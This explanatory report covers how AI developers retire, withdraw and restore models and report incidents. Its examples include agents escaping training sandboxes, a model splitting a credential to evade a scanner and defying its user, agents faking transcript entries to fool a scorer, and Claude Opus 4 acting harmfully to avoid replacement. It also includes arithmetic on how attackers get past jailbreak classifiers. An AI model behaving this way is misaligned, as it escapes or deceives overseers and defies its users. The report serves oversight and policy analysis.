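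Anthropic has shortened the minimum notice it promises before retiring a model, from at least six months in autumn 2024 to 60 days now. It partly makes up for this by publishing the earliest date on which each active model could be retired, such as 9 November 2027 for Claude Fable 5.2. Microsoft usually keeps a model available for 18 months after general release, which gives customers a similar date to plan around.

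Sixty days' notice is tight even for a small shop. The retailer's first trial took eight weeks, so if a replacement needed the same trial and staff began on the day of the notice, they would finish with four days to spare. OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests on both models and compare answers, speed and cost before they switch. The paired method that counts answers changing from right to wrong or wrong to right suits this well, but only works while the old model is still running, so staff should save its answers to the test cases early.

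Vendors can also shut down test tools. OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the shutdown date for its evaluation service and for the prompts customers had stored with it. For customers who have run out of time, Google Cloud suggests moving to the recommended model, testing the most critical features and deploying as usual. This gets a broken service running again but leaves rarer faults for its users to find.

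### The two removals of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Paying customers protested, and the company reversed its decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. It restored the model for paid subscribers, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, assured them of ample notice before any future retirement (Nairametrics, 2026). OpenAI (2026) later explained that some users had needed more time to move creative work to another model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

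On 29 January 2026, the company announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, 15 days later. It argued that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 now offered more control over tone, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Campaigners objected in the *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) that this was not the "plenty of notice" they had been promised.

The 0.1% figure may understate GPT-4o's popularity among the users who could choose it. If it is a share of all ChatGPT users, the denominator includes free users, who could not choose GPT-4o after August 2025. Even 0.1% of the 500 million weekly users that ChatGPT had in spring 2025 would be half a million people.

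OpenAI still had good reasons to retire GPT-4o. Critics had called one version of it almost sycophantic, and users were protesting partly because its successor seemed cold (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The warmth they wanted to keep was close to the flattery that OpenAI had rolled back in April 2025. But fifteen days was a poor way to keep Altman's promise, and the company could have given subscribers several months before retiring the model, as it did for many developers.

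Business and education customers kept GPT-4o until 3 April inside custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular task. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, custom GPTs on retired models moved automatically to the closest newer model, whether or not their owners had tested the change. OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March, less than four weeks after GPT-4o's general retirement, although GPT-5.1 was one of the two models it had offered as an improvement on GPT-4o.

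### Keeping old models

A company can stop serving a model without deleting it. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promises to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of models with significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It considers this a cheap first step, whereas serving old models is expensive because the cost grows roughly in proportion to the number of models on offer.

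Anthropic says that retiring a model is a loss to users, and to researchers who want to compare old models with new ones. It also cites a safety risk, because in fictional test scenarios Claude Opus 4 behaved harmfully to avoid being replaced when it had no other option. More speculatively, the company thinks models might have interests that matter morally. It therefore interviews each model before retirement and records any preferences, without promising to act on them.

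Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through the full process. Anthropic retired it on 5 January 2026, but paying users can still choose it in the company's chat service and developers can apply for access, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The company has not promised the same access for other models.

Saved weights alone may not be enough to investigate an old fault. Anthropic's three bugs of August 2025 were in the software that ran the models, so someone who reloaded the same weights on today's servers would not see them. An operator who may have to explain an old answer, for example in a refund dispute, should also keep the prompt, filters, tool versions and a record of the serving software.

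## When should a withdrawn model be allowed back into service?

A company that has kept a withdrawn model and its supporting software can often switch both back on within minutes. Deciding whether to takes longer, and the people who most want the model back tend to hold most of the evidence about it. Aviation regulators faced a similar problem with the Boeing 737 MAX, which they grounded in 2019 after two crashes, and nuclear plant operators face it when they restart a reactor after a fault.

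Deciding whether to return a withdrawn model to service means answering six questions. The table lists the answers for the furniture retailer's assistant, which came back in week 27 without its refund tool.

| Question | The retailer's answer | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Do staff know the cause? | The order-lookup tool never checked whose order it was showing | A second fault may cause the same leak |
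| Does the repair stop the original fault and variants of it? | The leak and 200 variants fail | Engineers may have seen the variants while writing the fix |
| What does the repair break? | The old refund cases still pass | Customers who ordered without an account can't look up their orders |
| Who outside the team has tested it? | A freelance tester wrote the variants | She had only two days |
| How limited is the first return? | No refund tool for three weeks | Some faults appear only once the tool is back |
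| Who signs? | The security lead, who did not write the fix | Managers with a long telephone queue may press for a yes |

Knowing the cause affects how much testing is enough. If 200 attempts produce no leak, the retailer can say with 95% confidence only that the true leak rate is below about 1.5%. Over 10,000 lookups, a rate just under that could still leak about 150 addresses. The retailer can accept this weak result because the repair is a line of ordinary code that compares the customer's account with the order, and a programmer can read it. Nobody can read a retrained classifier that way, so the case for bringing it back depends almost entirely on tests. If staff don't know the cause, they may still bring a system back, but for fewer users and with the suspect part switched off.

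The re-admission record should also list the conditions under which the system would be withdrawn again. A review date helps too, because without one, a system that nobody has time to retest is effectively retired without anyone having decided on it.

### The withdrawal and return of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. Anthropic gave Fable 5 heavy safeguards and released it to the public. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to trusted partners working on cyber defence.

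| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 12 June | The US government bars foreign nationals from using them, and Anthropic suspends both for everyone |
| 26 June | The government lets selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts its controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time and gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company understood the concern to be a jailbreak, for which officials had so far given it only verbal evidence. Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 into identifying several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

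The government feared that hostile users could get past the safeguards. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reported that the administration was worried about military and intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia, and that the director of the CIA had compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons. The government's case was stronger than one jailbreak might suggest because, by Anthropic's own account, the model behind Fable 5's safeguards finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. The bypass surfaced within three days of release and might have been the first of many. Microsoft's rule of containing first and investigating afterwards would favour suspending the model while someone checked.

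Anthropic replied that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. It said weaker models could find the same flaws, and all eight models it tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models, could write the same exploit demonstration. The company also argued that no developer can yet block every jailbreak, and that governments would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if they recalled a model over each narrow one.

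The comparison with weaker models is good evidence about what the Amazon researchers obtained, but weaker evidence about what else the same technique could obtain, because finding that out requires trying it on harder targets. Anthropic reports that the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos, but does not say how many attempts, or what kind, it based that finding on.

Mythos 5 returned to service before Fable 5, although it has fewer safeguards. This order makes sense if the danger depends mainly on who is using the model. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited "significant progress" in a letter of 26 June and cleared the model for "certain trusted partners". These were more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week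 government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Fable 5 followed five days later. Anthropic opened it to users worldwide on its own services at once, and its announcement mentions no trial stage.

The main repair was a new classifier that blocks over 99% of attempts with the reported technique. Anthropic expects the remaining answers to contain too little detail to help an attacker. It did not say how many more harmless coding requests the classifier blocks. Fable 5 already blocked many such requests on purpose, as a safety margin that a jailbreak must get past before it reaches anything dangerous. Anthropic believes the Amazon technique got no further than that margin. If so, the new classifier removed little danger and inconvenienced many programmers. That makes it easier to explain as a condition for the model's return than as an urgent repair.

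Anthropic says that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". A withdrawn model needs outside testing of this kind before it returns to service. But the verdict also covers the safeguards that were in place when the government stepped in, so it doesn't explain why the model was unacceptable on 12 June and acceptable on 30 June.

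Lutnick's second letter listed what Anthropic had agreed to in return for the lifting of controls. According to Sobhan, the company would look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. In more specific published commitments, Anthropic promised to give government testers early access to new models and their safeguards, rapid notice of significant jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. It also promised to work on a common industry standard. These commitments may well make later releases safer, but they are not evidence that Fable 5 was safe to bring back on 1 July.

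### How much does "over 99% blocked" prove?

Testers can use the arithmetic for catching a one-in-100 fault to check a claim that a classifier blocks a technique more than 99% of the time. For 95% confidence, they need enough failed attempts, n, that a classifier letting through 1% would pass by chance no more than 5% of the time:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

They therefore need 299 independent attempts with no successes. Supporting the same claim takes 473 attempts if one succeeds and 628 if two do. Even a classifier that blocks 99.5% of attempts would fail the 299-attempt test about 78% of the time. Testers should set the number of attempts beforehand, because a team that keeps extending a failed test may eventually pass it by luck.

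The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, which they often aren't in test sets. Suppose the 299 attempts consist of 13 wordings, each sent 23 times. If the classifier always responds the same way to the same wording, the testers have only 13 independent results. With no successes in 13 attempts, they can rule out only success rates above about 21%.

An attacker's attempts are even less independent, because the attacker learns from each refusal. If every attempt had a 0.1% chance of success, an attacker would succeed at least once in 300 attempts about 26% of the time. If the attacker learned enough to raise that chance to 1% for the second hundred attempts and 5% for the third, the probability of at least one success would be 99.8%.

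The attacker also needs only one success, whereas a blocking rate is an average. Even if the chance of success stays at 1% per attempt, someone who makes 299 attempts has a 95% chance of getting through at least once. The successful prompt may then work repeatedly, and the attacker can sell it.

Limiting the number of attempts helps a great deal. If a company suspends an account after ten blocked attempts, an attacker with a 1% chance of success on each attempt will succeed from any one account less than 10% of the time. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to study jailbreaks and respond to them. A blocking rate is therefore more informative when the company also reports how many attempts it allows and how quickly it notices them.

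If attackers adapt, the risk of bringing the model back is better measured by how long skilled people take to break the safeguards, when free to change their approach, than by the share of Amazon-style prompts that the new classifier blocks. Before launch, Anthropic's staff, government testers and private organisations spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful tasks. But the UK AI Security Institute's testers got past the safeguards for single questions within hours.

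### How OpenAI restarted its models

OpenAI had withdrawn and restored an internal model before the Hugging Face breach came to light. The model works alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how it misbehaved. In one task, its user wanted the results posted only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the benchmark's instructions said to post them on GitHub, a public code site. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its test environment, then published the results on GitHub. In another task, it split a login credential in two to get it past a scanner.

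After pausing access, staff built new tests from these failures and trained the model to retain its instructions during long runs. They added a monitor that examines a whole run and can pause it, because steps that look acceptable individually may not look acceptable together. They then replayed some of the old failures with the new safeguards in place and restored access for a limited group.

OpenAI notes that the model may not attempt the same bad action when a case is replayed, so a clean replay may not test the monitor at all. If staff replay 40 cases, the model misbehaves in ten, and the monitor catches nine of those, the monitor's success rate is 90%, even though 39 of the 40 replays ended without a missed problem.

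The other weakness is how OpenAI judged severity. It classed all the misses as low-severity, including one in which the model issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop on that machine. The command timed out before it ran. That is a near miss by the definition used here, and a re-admission review should judge it by what would have happened if the command had worked.

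After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters on any work that could execute code or use tools able to reach the internet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how that work restarted. Staff first restored a limited, more secure way to run code, then decided whether each kind of training or testing job could safely resume. Some jobs needed further changes first. OpenAI did not bring back the model mainly responsible for the breach, but encrypted it and cut off researchers' access.

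If each job is approved separately, harmless work can resume while dangerous work waits. OpenAI put the strictest controls on hacking-related work and on Astra, an upcoming model that it thought might have critical hacking abilities. It moved safety and alignment research to secure environments first. Jobs that run untrusted code need stronger isolation, and the network should stay secure even if an attacker takes over one job or one supporting service. Monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power a job uses, so a job that takes 1,000 chip-hours needs roughly 200 more.

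OpenAI also paused one stage of training for two weeks on models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that this was the first time the company had paused development over safety. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior safety staff, makes recommendations to the company's leaders, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board provides independent oversight of this work, but these roles do not establish who approves a restart.

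### Repairs that fit only the reported fault

Engineers under pressure to restore a system tend to fix only the immediate fault. OpenAI's July repair closed one route to the internet, and its agents found another within a day of the restart. Something similar happened in September, after much more work. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reported that the upgrades made after the Hugging Face breach had proved insufficient. A research model had used a configuration error to get limited internet access and contacted another company's chatbot.

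OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models in late September and promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). It restarted training on 1 October, less than a week after the announcement (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*).

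This time OpenAI looked for faults beyond the one it knew about by setting teams of AI agents to break out of the training environment. Since July the company had removed some of the environment's outside connections but kept those for performance data, logs and identity checks. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI恢复最强AI模型训练 切断互联网访问以防意外* (2026), a Chinese account of Bloomberg's reporting, nearly all of the remaining services had flaws that gave the agents limited internet access. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* also lists escapes from hardened virtual machines and messages passed between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI patched the flaws and is training its most advanced models without internet access until it considers its safeguards strong enough.

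Cutting off internet access is a broader repair than fixing one setting because it is meant to block routes that nobody has found yet, but agents can still find a way around the block. The exercise found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, that could have let attackers run their own code on other people's systems. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying error in February without knowing it was dangerous, and had not released a new version. A team that checked only for published security warnings would have missed the flaw.

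Two teams looking for flaws separately can give a rough estimate of how many remain, which a long list of fixed flaws doesn't show. If one team finds 20 flaws, the other finds 15, and 12 are the same, the estimated total is 20 × 15 ÷ 12 = 25. Together the teams have found 23, which leaves about two. If only five are the same, the estimate rises to 60, with 30 still to find. The true total is probably higher in both cases, because both teams tend to find the easy flaws.

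Outside testers also need to check the repairs. In October, METR and Redwood Research reported vulnerabilities they had found in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of these vulnerabilities to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but Reuters reported that the two groups had not verified the fixes.

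A small operator can guard against narrow repairs by keeping some of its test cases secret. The retailer's tester might show the engineers only 100 of her 200 variants. If the repaired assistant passes all 100 known cases but leaks an address in 12 of the hidden ones, the fix works on the examples the engineers saw but hasn't removed the underlying fault. Once the engineers have seen those 12 failures, the tester has to write new variants for the next round.

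### Return by negotiation

A return can also go wrong because nobody has said what would justify it. After the partial return of Mythos 5, Wingrove and Metz reported that it was still unclear what the government had required of Anthropic. Officials had told the company that they would lift the restrictions once it had addressed their security concerns, but only they could decide when it had done so. Senior executives, including the co-founder Tom Brown, held the talks with senior officials, including Lutnick. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took a hands-off role, which reduced friction.

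Both sides had interests beyond the jailbreak. Bove notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and relied on federal contracts, and that the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military use. Lutnick described the two weeks of work as ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests, a much broader aim than closing a security hole. The return may still have been sound, but the public evidence fits a technical decision and a political bargain about equally well, so customers can't use it to predict the next decision. Some European lawmakers called Washington's ability to cut off access a "kill switch", and Lutnick kept the power to reimpose controls if circumstances changed.

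The order's use of export controls made a clear standard for return to service less likely, because those controls govern who may receive a technology and include no test of whether a model's safeguards work. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's summary, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, describes the order as an escalation in the use of export controls. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a process set by statute and "grounded in technical facts".

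Companies can be just as vague when they answer only to themselves. FoloToy, a Singapore company, briefly stopped selling its AI teddy bear, Kumma, and its other AI toys after researchers at the US PIRG Education Fund published a safety report. OpenAI suspended the company's access to its models for breaking rules that protect children. Futurism reported that sales resumed after a "full week of rigorous review", with the holiday shopping season approaching. A week may be long enough to change a filter, but whether it was long enough here depends on what the testers tried and what they counted as a pass.

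Pauses in training raise the same difficulty, because the length of a pause doesn't show whether the work was complete. OpenAI paused for two weeks in the summer and about one week in September. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that companies should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards (*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, Axios, 2026). That is better than a fixed delay, but only if someone has set the standards.

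OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal safety policy, committed it to pause development of a model that reached the "Critical" level of risk. Anthropic once promised to pause training if a model's abilities exceeded the company's ability to control it, but withdrew that promise in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's conditions for starting again were looser than its condition for stopping, because staff could meet them just by changing their minds. It wanted "more evidence of alignment" before its largest run, and it wanted to be "confident" before resuming after the September escape.

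A usable standard would list the tests, the pass marks, the outside testers and the person who approves the model's return, and the company would write it before anyone knew the results. For a model withdrawn over a jailbreak, it might require that outside testers fail to make the jailbreak work again in 40 hours of trying, that the share of harmless coding requests blocked rise by no more than half a percentage point, and that the model serve 5% of its users for a week before the rest. Reviewers could add a test in response to new evidence, but they could not drop one the model had failed. The company could publish the pass marks and keep the test prompts private, so that attackers would not know exactly what the testers had tried.

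## Who must be told about an incident, and who investigates it?

Governments have begun to require incident reports from the companies that train the largest AI models. Most of these rules apply only after someone gets hurt, and the company that files the report usually investigates the incident too. For example, outsiders examined the Hugging Face breach only because OpenAI allowed it.

### The reporting duties

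Four sets of rules matter most to a developer that works in both the United States and Europe, but only two of them, SB 53 and the EU code, apply in December 2026.

| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | What counts | Deadline | Does the public see the report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, since 1 January 2026 | Frontier developers, to the state Office of Emergency Services | Deaths or injuries from stolen weights or loss of control, catastrophic harm, some deception by models | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | No, only a yearly anonymised summary from 2027 |
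| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers, to a new office in the Department of Financial Services | Much the same as in California | 72 hours | No, but the office reports yearly |
| EU code of practice, since August 2025 | Signatories with the most capable general-purpose models, to the EU's AI Office | Serious harm to people, rights, property or infrastructure, and serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | No |
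| Article 73 of the EU AI Act, from 2 December 2027 | Providers of high-risk systems, to a national authority | Serious harm to people, rights, property, the environment or infrastructure | 2, 10 or 15 days | No |

SB 53 covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It defines catastrophic harm, roughly, as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring also counts as an incident, even if no one is hurt, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

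The EU code is voluntary, but the AI Act already requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The code sets deadlines for these reports, giving signatories two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

Article 73 applies to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or rank emergency calls. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July, postponed the rules for such uses to 2 December 2027 and for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028. Article 73 requires a provider investigating an incident to tell the authorities before altering the system in ways that could hide the cause.

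To see how the rules combine, suppose a large developer has signed the EU code and rents its model to a software company. The company's dispatch agent ranks emergency calls for ambulance services in Sacramento, Albany and Lyon. On 1 March 2028 the agent starts closing calls to meet a waiting-time target, and it ignores dispatchers who try to reopen them. One patient dies in each city. On 3 March both companies establish that the agent played a part in the deaths.

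| Due | Who reports | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March | Developer | Police or a public safety agency, under California law, if callers are still in danger |
| 6 March | Developer | New York's new office |
| 13 March | Developer | The EU's AI Office |
| 13 March | Dispatch company | The French authority for high-risk systems |
| 18 March | Developer | California's Office of Emergency Services |

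The developer would then update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it had resolved the incident, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Its duties to the two states depend on whether an agent that ignores dispatchers counts as a "loss of control", and its lawyers might argue that this was an ordinary product fault. If the incident had happened in December 2026, the developer would have had to report it only to California and the AI Office.

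Suppose instead that a dispatcher in each city notices the closed calls within a minute and sends the ambulances by hand. The developer would probably not have to report the fault to anyone, even though it is the same fault. The furniture retailer, whose assistant gave a customer a stranger's address, would not have to report its incident under these four rules either, though European data protection law might require a report if the stranger lived in the EU.

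The Hugging Face breach is harder to classify. It caused no known death or injury, so under SB 53 it would have to qualify as deception. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that agents had faked some entries in their own transcripts during a test that nobody designed to provoke deception. But in the cases they saw, the faked entries were aimed at an automated scorer, not people, and it is debatable whether that subverts a developer's monitoring. The EU code fits better because it lists cyberattacks, but a company could argue that the rules cover only models sold in Europe, and about 95% of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI never released.

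### What a useful report contains

California's reporting form needs to cover only the date, a short plain description of the event, why it qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model. An official who received such a report about the dispatch case would know that people had died but not why.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts methods from accident research and sorts the possible causes of an incident into three groups. System factors are choices made in building the agent, such as its training data, system prompt and scaffolding (the code that connects the model to its tools). Contextual factors are specific to a particular use, such as a vague task, a broken tool or a web page with planted instructions. Cognitive errors are failures in what the agent notices, understands, decides or does. They come last in the chain of causes and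 usually result from something in one of the other groups.

In the dispatch case, the agent may have made a cognitive error by treating closing a call as a way to shorten the wait. The target may have been badly worded, or the scaffolding may have failed to pass on the dispatchers' corrections. The dispatch company would reword the target, while the developer would need to fix a model that disregards corrections it has clearly received.

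Investigators need three kinds of record to tell these explanations apart. Activity logs, including the agent's written reasoning, show whether the corrections reached it. System documentation shows which model, prompt and settings were running. Information about the tools shows whether the command to reopen a call worked.

Public incident databases rarely contain such records, because they depend on volunteers and published material. Not everything should be published, since the logs here would contain callers' medical details. Ezell and colleagues therefore separate what belongs in the report from what a company should keep and give investigators on request. The EU code goes further than California by requiring the chain of events and an analysis of the root cause. When Ezell and colleagues wrote about a draft of the code, the EU had not yet explained how to do this analysis.

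### Choices in designing a reporting system

How candidly companies report incidents depends partly on what officials do with the reports. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2026) compared reporting systems in nine US industries, including dams, pesticides and nuclear power. They describe each system by seven design choices: its goal, who reports to whom, the type of incident, how close the event came to harm, whether reporting is compulsory, who learns the reporter's identity and what the recipient does after receiving a report.

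A reporting system's goal shapes most of its other design choices. A system can help an industry learn or hold a company to account, but few do both well, because people who fear a fine won't volunteer their mistakes. Regulators usually run the compulsory systems. Learning systems often work better under an agency that cannot punish anyone. NASA, for example, runs aviation's confidential reporting scheme for the regulator. Wei and Heim suggest that governments may need several systems, each with one goal.

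On this view, SB 53 is mainly an accountability law. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to report. Penalties are a sensible way to handle deaths, which a company can't easily hide and the state shouldn't leave to goodwill. They do little for near misses such as the dispatchers' quick rescue, which would offer the same lesson without any deaths. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, would count unauthorised access to weights, deception of the developer and loss of control as incidents even if they caused no harm.

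A voluntary, confidential channel for reporting near misses would also be useful, though anonymity is harder to provide in AI than in aviation. Thousands of pilots could have written a given report about a missed runway light, but so few companies train frontier models that a competitor could often guess which one had the incident.

Wei and Heim also recommend collecting reports from many kinds of people. Farm workers, doctors and poison control centres all report harm from pesticides, and each sees only part of it. California lets members of the public report AI incidents as well. Such reports might have helped in the Hugging Face case, where the victim noticed the break-in before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible.

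### The METR and Redwood Research investigation

OpenAI invited two staff members of METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research to study how its agents had behaved. The three agreed terms with the company on 29 July 2026 and published on 26 August. They planned to spend two days on OpenAI's premises, but the company asked them back twice and they spent six days there in total.

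The extra visits changed the result, and the public would have read a different account if the inquiry had ended after two days. At first OpenAI gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which its staff had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the last visit it supplied an overlapping set of 1,196, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) quotes Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who wrote afterwards that the investigators' understanding of the agents' aims had "shifted greatly" during that visit.

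The investigators also had about 1.2 million entries from the message board, and they spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not run the main model, which OpenAI said was unavailable to its own researchers too. To see what they were missing, they picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to a transcript. They concluded that the agents whose transcripts they had accounted for well over 95% of relevant activity on the board, although gaps in those transcripts meant they could read only a little over 90% of it. A sample of 100 is small for such a claim, because it gives 95% confidence in a figure above 95% only if at most one message went untraced.

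Nobody could have read all 1,300 transcripts in six days. Many ran to millions of tokens. Even at one million tokens each, or roughly 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours per transcript and 65,000 hours in total. The investigators gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The model made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. They found no case of it lying but were not confident that they would have noticed.

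OpenAI limited the inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the message board that staff saw in May and the later break-in on OpenAI's own network. The agreed questions covered which models took part, their instructions, actions and reasoning, any concealment or collaboration, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test had contributed. They did not cover the company's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned repairs. The inquiry therefore could not address why staff let the test continue on 27 June, a question that matters more for incident response than anything the agents wrote.

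The company could remove any non-public information except a general description of the scope and terms. The investigators were allowed to say whether it had removed anything important, and they reported no important redactions beyond those marked in the text. One of the marked redactions covers how OpenAI trained and used the main model, which is where an investigator would look for the origin of the behaviour.

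METR took no payment, but OpenAI gave it free use of Sol, which the investigators estimated was worth about $400,000. METR could probably have paid for this itself, since it reported in August that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. A university group could not have paid, and an official investigator would need a budget for computing as well as salaries.

Jackson and Ford credit OpenAI with inviting respected researchers but object that a company with so much at stake decided who investigated and what they saw. The objection is fair, and the changed findings support it. Still, the inquiry produced more than a company statement would have. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it, rather than to steal test answers, as early reports had said. That problem calls for a different fix than protecting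 the answers better.

### Looking for root causes

METR had published a plan for much deeper inquiries on 28 July, the day before it agreed terms with OpenAI. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that companies would log every incident in which an agent acts against its developer's intentions, and that independent researchers would lead or review the inquiries into the worst ones. The researchers would ask whether the agent would have done something more harmful in other circumstances, which parts of its training encouraged the behaviour, and whether the planned fix addresses that cause. The August inquiry covered none of these questions.

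Answering these questions takes more access than OpenAI gave. Investigators would run the models themselves, try to reproduce the behaviour, interview staff and search the training data for similar episodes. In the most thorough version, researchers would also remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour disappears. METR expects a full inquiry to last weeks or months and suggests publishing basic facts earlier. There would be many incidents to investigate. By May, METR had documented 44 at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

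The terms of access can vary widely even at one company, as METR's work at Anthropic shows. In March a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and found several new vulnerabilities. For a much lighter study in October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's own internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November, omits most of the evidence METR had found most informative, which Anthropic redacted because it might help other developers move faster. Jurkovic and colleagues expect better terms in future, after Anthropic promised independent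 evaluators more access.

On 30 September, METR's president told a Senate subcommittee what the investigators had found (Painter (2026), in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). OpenAI's Sam Altman had declined to appear, according to Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*. Senators therefore heard about the breach from a non-profit that knew the details with OpenAI's permission. Senator Andy Kim worried that companies may never report many other incidents. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, makes the same point and cites an OpenAI employee who told TIME that related incidents had been happening internally "for a while".

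Senators have tried to fill the gap by sending letters. Josh Hawley, who chairs the subcommittee, sent Altman 16 questions, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. In a letter reproduced by Capitol Releases, another senator asked whether OpenAI had restricted what METR and Redwood could see. Toh (2026) argues in *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* that lawmakers should examine systemic failures and use the results to write regulation. Congressional committees can issue subpoenas, but they don't have a standing team that can reconstruct an incident from a million log entries.

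### A federal investigator

In a Guardian article summarised in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI propose a permanent body to investigate AI incidents. It could demand documents and testimony, examine the systems involved and bring in outside experts such as METR. They base the proposal on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents but does not regulate airlines. They argue that no existing agency has both the mandate and the expertise to examine what happened at OpenAI.

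Companies will object that investigators would see trade secrets, and the redactions at OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that they take this concern seriously. Arnold and Llerena propose protecting confidential information by law and limiting each inquiry to the incident that triggered it. This should work for most secrets, because an investigator can read a training method without publishing it. It works less well if the training method caused the incident, since other developers need to know enough about it to avoid the same mistake. In that case the investigator, not the company, should decide how much to publish.

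Security is a stronger reason for caution. Attackers can learn how to get in from a report on how agents escaped, and the investigators become a target. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys and later probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Wei and Heim note that sharing information about security flaws carries risks that sharing information about safety hazards does not. The investigator could reduce these risks by keeping the most sensitive material on the company's premises, as METR and Redwood did, and by withholding technical details until the company has fixed the flaw.

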